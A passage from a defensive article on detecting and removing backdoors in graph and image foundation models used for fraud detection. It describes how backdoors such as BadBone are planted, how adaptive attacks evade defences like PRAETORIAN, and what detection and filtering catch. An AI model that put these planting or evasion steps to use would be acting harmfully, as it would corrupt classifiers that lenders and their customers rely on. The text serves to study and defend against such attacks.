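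The limit applies only to the kind of attachment the lender tested, and a backdoor might respond to something quite different. In Zhang and colleagues' attack on Cora, the trigger was a node with up to 14 of its 1,433 keywords altered. There are about $10^{33}$ ways to choose 14 keywords, and even if many of them activate the backdoor, random testing could easily miss them all.

With the weights, the lender can search for triggers as an attacker would, by repeatedly adjusting the features of the attached accounts to make the target look more honest. This search will often succeed on a clean model too. Zhang and colleagues' search did, but they had to alter far more of the trigger node's features than with a tampered encoder. An unusually small trigger could therefore be a warning sign, although the lender would need a clean model for comparison.

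### Why the test needs a clean baseline

The hand-set encoder in the earlier examples contains no backdoor, yet a single payment from the old account S lowered P's probability of fraud from 0.92 to 0.01. A model that uses neighbours is supposed to respond to them, so some predictions will change when the neighbours do, even if nobody has tampered with the model.

*ZeroGAR* measured how much this matters for 13 untampered models that classify nodes from text without labels. Four of them compare node embeddings from a GNN with class descriptions, four give a language model the graph written out as text, and five give a language model the graph as vectors, called graph tokens. The researchers prepared each attack on a separate GNN and then used it on all 13 models, so they didn't need those models' weights. The table shows the average relative loss of accuracy over six graphs, where a fall from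 50% to 40% counts as a loss of 20%.

| Type of model | Added nodes | Changed links | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN and class descriptions | 19.22% | 18.37% | 8.28% |
| Language model, graph as text | 0.69% | 3.10% | 21.19% |
| Language model, graph tokens | 7.01% | 2.45% | 20.27% |

Adding 120 nodes to Cora's 2,708 reduced GraphCLIP's accuracy from 63% to 46%. The models that received the graph as text lost almost no accuracy from added nodes, because they could still rely on the target's own text. They did much worse when the attacker rewrote that text. A lender that tested such a model only by adding nodes would miss its main weakness.

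The baseline also has to be similar to the model under test, because the average loss from added nodes ranged from 9% for G2P2 to 42% for ZeroG among the four GNN-based models, all of them clean. The best baseline is a copy of the same model that the lender has pre-trained itself. This is feasible for a small model like Acacia, but not for GraphBFF. The lender's own GNN is a rougher substitute.

Suppose the 300 attachments change 45 ratings in the downloaded model and 40 in the baseline. That difference could easily be due to chance. If they instead change 150 ratings in the downloaded model, the lender has good reason to reject it, whether the cause is a backdoor or a natural weakness. The lender should also attach the same accounts to honest customers. A backdoor designed to produce "honest" ratings changes ratings only in that direction, whereas an unstable model may also start to rate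 honest customers as fraudulent.

### Repeating the tests after customisation

Some backdoors could stay inactive until the user adapts the downloaded model. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built one for image models in *BadBone*. The attacker supplies the model, and the user keeps its weights frozen and trains a visual prompt, a frame of pixels around each image that adapts the model to a new task. A visual prompt is similar to a graph prompt.

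To plant the backdoor, the attacker first trains a prompt as the user might. The attacker then changes the model's weights so that, when the prompt is present, the model assigns images with a small white square to a class the attacker chose, but still classifies other images correctly. The attacker repeats both steps once. The backdoor still works when the user later trains a different prompt on different images.

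Before customisation, the white square made the model assign images to the attacker's class 0.10% of the time, the same rate as in a clean model. After customisation, it did so 97% to 99% of the time on three datasets with ResNet50, a common image network, and 97% of the time on a smaller network with a differently shaped prompt.

Accuracy tests gave conflicting evidence of tampering. On the task the model was originally trained for, the tampered ResNet50 scored 72% and the clean one 76%, so a user who checked the published score might notice. But on the user's own task, sorting everyday photographs into ten classes, the tampered model scored 91% and the clean one 52%, because the attacker had already trained the tampered model on similar images. A user who chose between them by accuracy on this task would have picked the one with the backdoor.

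Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that two of six published defences, Neural Cleanse and ABS, passed all six tampered models as clean. A third, MNTD, caught the larger models but missed most of the others. There is no known case of the attack outside the laboratory.

The attacker needs a rough idea of what the user will do with the model. When Yang, Wen and colleagues prepared the attack with photographs of faces and the user's task was to recognise animals and vehicles, the trigger still worked 79% of the time, but accuracy fell to about chance. BadBone doesn't show that the same method works on graphs, but CrossBA shows that a tampered graph encoder can carry a backdoor through prompt training.

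A lender should therefore repeat the accuracy and behavioural tests on the finished system, with its head, prompt and any fine-tuned weights in place. Most encoders can't be given these tests any earlier, because an encoder alone doesn't rate accounts as fraudulent or honest. The lender should test again after each later round of training and store a new hash for the version that passes.

### Cleaning a tampered training graph

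A team that trains its own model on a public graph can look for the attacker's nodes in the graph itself. Two methods from May 2026 do this for ordinary GNNs. Both assume the attacker attaches triggers to some training nodes and labels those nodes with the attacker's class.

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that a trigger has to influence its target strongly. The attacker can spread that influence over many nodes or concentrate it in a few. The paper's method, PRAETORIAN, gives every node two scores, one for each case.

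The internal-correlation score is used to find groups of trigger nodes that follow a common pattern. The program hides a node's features and restores them from its neighbours, much as GraphMAE does. A node that is unusually easy to restore gets a high score.

The external-influence score looks for single powerful nodes. The program blanks a node's features and measures how far its neighbours' predictions move. The example with P, Q and S shows the idea, using zeros for the blanked features:

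| Features blanked | P's average with its neighbours | P's probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3.7, 4.7) | 0.01 |
| Those of Q | (3, 3.7) | 0.02 |
| Those of S | (3.3, 1.3) | 0.84 |

Blanking Q barely matters, but blanking S reverses the prediction, so S gets the high score.

PRAETORIAN combines the two scores to find and remove suspicious nodes. It then trains a new classifier and penalises it for giving those nodes the attacker's class. The penalty is essential because when Yang, Tang and colleagues removed the suspicious nodes and retrained normally, attacks still succeeded 66% of the time on average. The classifier could still learn the backdoor from the nodes that PRAETORIAN had missed.

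They tested the full method with four attacks on four graphs (Cora, PubMed, OGB-arxiv and the photo-sharing network Flickr). The average attack success rate fell from 85.01% to 0.55%, while the best of four older defences left it at 35.05%. Accuracy was 0.62 points below that of a GNN trained on clean data. On clean graphs, the method flagged at most about three nodes on average. Processing OGB-arxiv, which has about 169,000 papers, took 27 minutes.

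An attacker who knows about PRAETORIAN can succeed more often. One version of the attack attaches a single trigger node only to nodes that already belong to the attacker's class, so no label looks wrong. In the hardest case, PRAETORIAN found 26% of the trigger nodes, and the attack still worked 18.1% of the time. Another version adds many nodes with random noise in their features. It reached success rates above 80% on Cora, but whoever maintains the graph would have a good chance of noticing so many odd nodes.

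*Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers an attack called SPEAR, which hides its trigger in the features of existing nodes and adds no nodes or links. The paper's method, CoGBD, learns how nodes and their neighbours normally fit together and flags the 3% that fit worst. It cuts the links of suspected trigger nodes and trains the classifier to be less confident in the labels of suspected targets, with more weight on the worst fits. Across 16 combinations of attack and graph, the attack's success rate with CoGBD was 0% in 11 and at most 7.27% in the other five. An older defence, RIGBD, looks for nodes whose predictions change when links are removed. On OGB-arxiv, SPEAR's success rate was 96.61% with RIGBD and 0% with CoGBD.

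PRAETORIAN's internal score treats nodes that are easy to restore as suspicious, whereas CoGBD treats nodes that are hard to restore as suspicious. Both can be right, because trigger nodes may resemble one another and still fit poorly with the accounts they are attached to. In fraud detection, however, CoGBD's rule might weaken the labels the bank needs most, because fraudsters who hide among honest accounts also fit poorly with their neighbours.

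CoGBD also flags 3% of nodes regardless of how many the attacker has tampered with or added. On OGB-arxiv that is about 4,100 nodes, but the attacker had tampered with or added only 2,260, so at least 45% of the flagged nodes were clean. The weighting limits the damage, and accuracy was never more than one point below an undefended GNN's.

The two papers report very different results for RIGBD. Both tested it against GTA on OGB-arxiv, with three trigger nodes on each of 565 targets. The attack succeeded 94.64% of the time in Yang, Tang and colleagues' tests and 0% of the time in Pan and colleagues' tests. A defence's performance evidently depends heavily on details of the set-up, so a team that uses PRAETORIAN or CoGBD on its own graph can't count on the published figures.

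### Cleaning a model without its training graph

PRAETORIAN and CoGBD need the training graph, which someone who downloads a finished encoder doesn't have. Even a team that has the graph may be unable to use either method unmodified, because both rely on training-node labels, and self-supervised pre-training has none. STAG plants its backdoor through text, without changing any labels.

The downloader can try to repair the weights instead. The backdoors in GTA and CrossBA survived fine-tuning, the obvious method, as did the triggers that GFM-BA found in clean encoders. CLP, a method for image models, removes the parts of the network that react most strongly to small changes in the input, and it needs no data. It suppressed BadBone's backdoor, but according to Help Net Security it also left the models too inaccurate to rely on.

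A lender that suspects a backdoor is therefore better off replacing the model than trying to repair it.

### Filtering new nodes and links

Filters act on the lender's own graph, so they can help whether the weakness comes from a supplier or was in the model all along. The usual filter removes links between nodes with dissimilar features, which works against crude triggers but not careful ones. In the tests by Pan and colleagues on OGB-arxiv, it cut GTA's success rate to 0.09%, but UGBA, which makes trigger nodes resemble their targets, still succeeded 92.73% of the time. GFM-BA also remained effective against a filter of this kind.

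Filtering can also make a clean model worse. *ZeroGAR* tested a similarity filter and a GNN with a comparable defense built in, on versions of Cora and Citeseer whose links an attacker had changed. Neither helped consistently, and the defended GNN was substantially less accurate on clean graphs. The paper suggests that a fixed similarity threshold doesn't suit every graph.

A bank has information that these general filters ignore, such as when each link appeared. It could score every account twice, once with all its links and once without those from the past month. P would score 0.01 with the payment from S and 0.92 without it. The bank can send any account with a gap this large to an investigator without deciding which score is right. The date of the link matters more here than the age of the account, because S is ten years old. A fraudster could still evade this check by waiting a month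 after making the payment, and some honest customers will have large gaps because their business has changed. The papers discussed here don't test this rule, so a bank would have to try it on past cases first.

The bank can also limit what an attacker learns. GFM-BA's attacker has to try several triggers and watch the results. The bank would slow that search by showing customers only a decision, not a score, and by delaying some decisions.

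### Human review

People can catch wrong predictions, whatever the cause, if they check the underlying records instead of just confirming the model's score. Review is most valuable before decisions that would do a lot of harm if wrong or are hard to reverse, such as freezing an account, refusing a loan or lifting an existing freeze.

Reviewing only the model's alarms would not reveal a backdoor that makes fraudulent accounts look honest, because those accounts raise no alarm. The lender therefore also needs to review a random sample of accounts that the model rates as honest. Suppose a trigger has hidden 180 fraudulent accounts and investigators check 1% of all accounts with an honest rating. The probability that at least one of the 180 is in the sample is

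$$1-0.99^{180}\approx0.84$$

The investigators still have to recognise the fraud. If they do, they can search the rest of the graph for the same attached accounts, and the lender can switch to its own GNN in the meantime.

### Which check catches what

The table compares the checks across five kinds of problem. "Supplier" includes a company hired to adapt a model or write a prompt, and "training graph" means outside data that the lender uses when it trains a model itself.

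| Check | Malicious code in the download | Weights replaced after release | Backdoor planted by the supplier | Weakness in an untampered model | Tampered training graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using one's own GNN instead | Avoids the supplier's code | Avoids it | Avoids it | No | Avoids it if all the data is the lender's own |
| Pinned version and hash | Only code added later | Yes, if the hash is older than the change | No | No | Only later changes |
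| Signature | Only if the attacker can't sign as the developer | Only if the attacker can't sign as the developer | No | No | Only changes made after signing |
| Safe format and isolation | Prevents or limits most harm | No | No | No | No |
| Malware scan | Often | No | No | No | No |
| Accuracy on ordinary data | No | If accuracy changes | If accuracy changes | No | If accuracy changes |
| Attached test nodes, with a clean baseline | No | Triggers like those tried | Triggers like those tried | Triggers like those tried | Triggers like those tried |
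| PRAETORIAN or CoGBD | No | No | No | No | Often, for GNNs trained on labels |
| Filtering of new links | No | Mostly crude triggers | Mostly crude triggers | Mostly crude triggers | Mostly crude triggers |
| Human review, with random samples | No | Some wrong decisions | Some wrong decisions | Some wrong decisions | Some wrong decisions |
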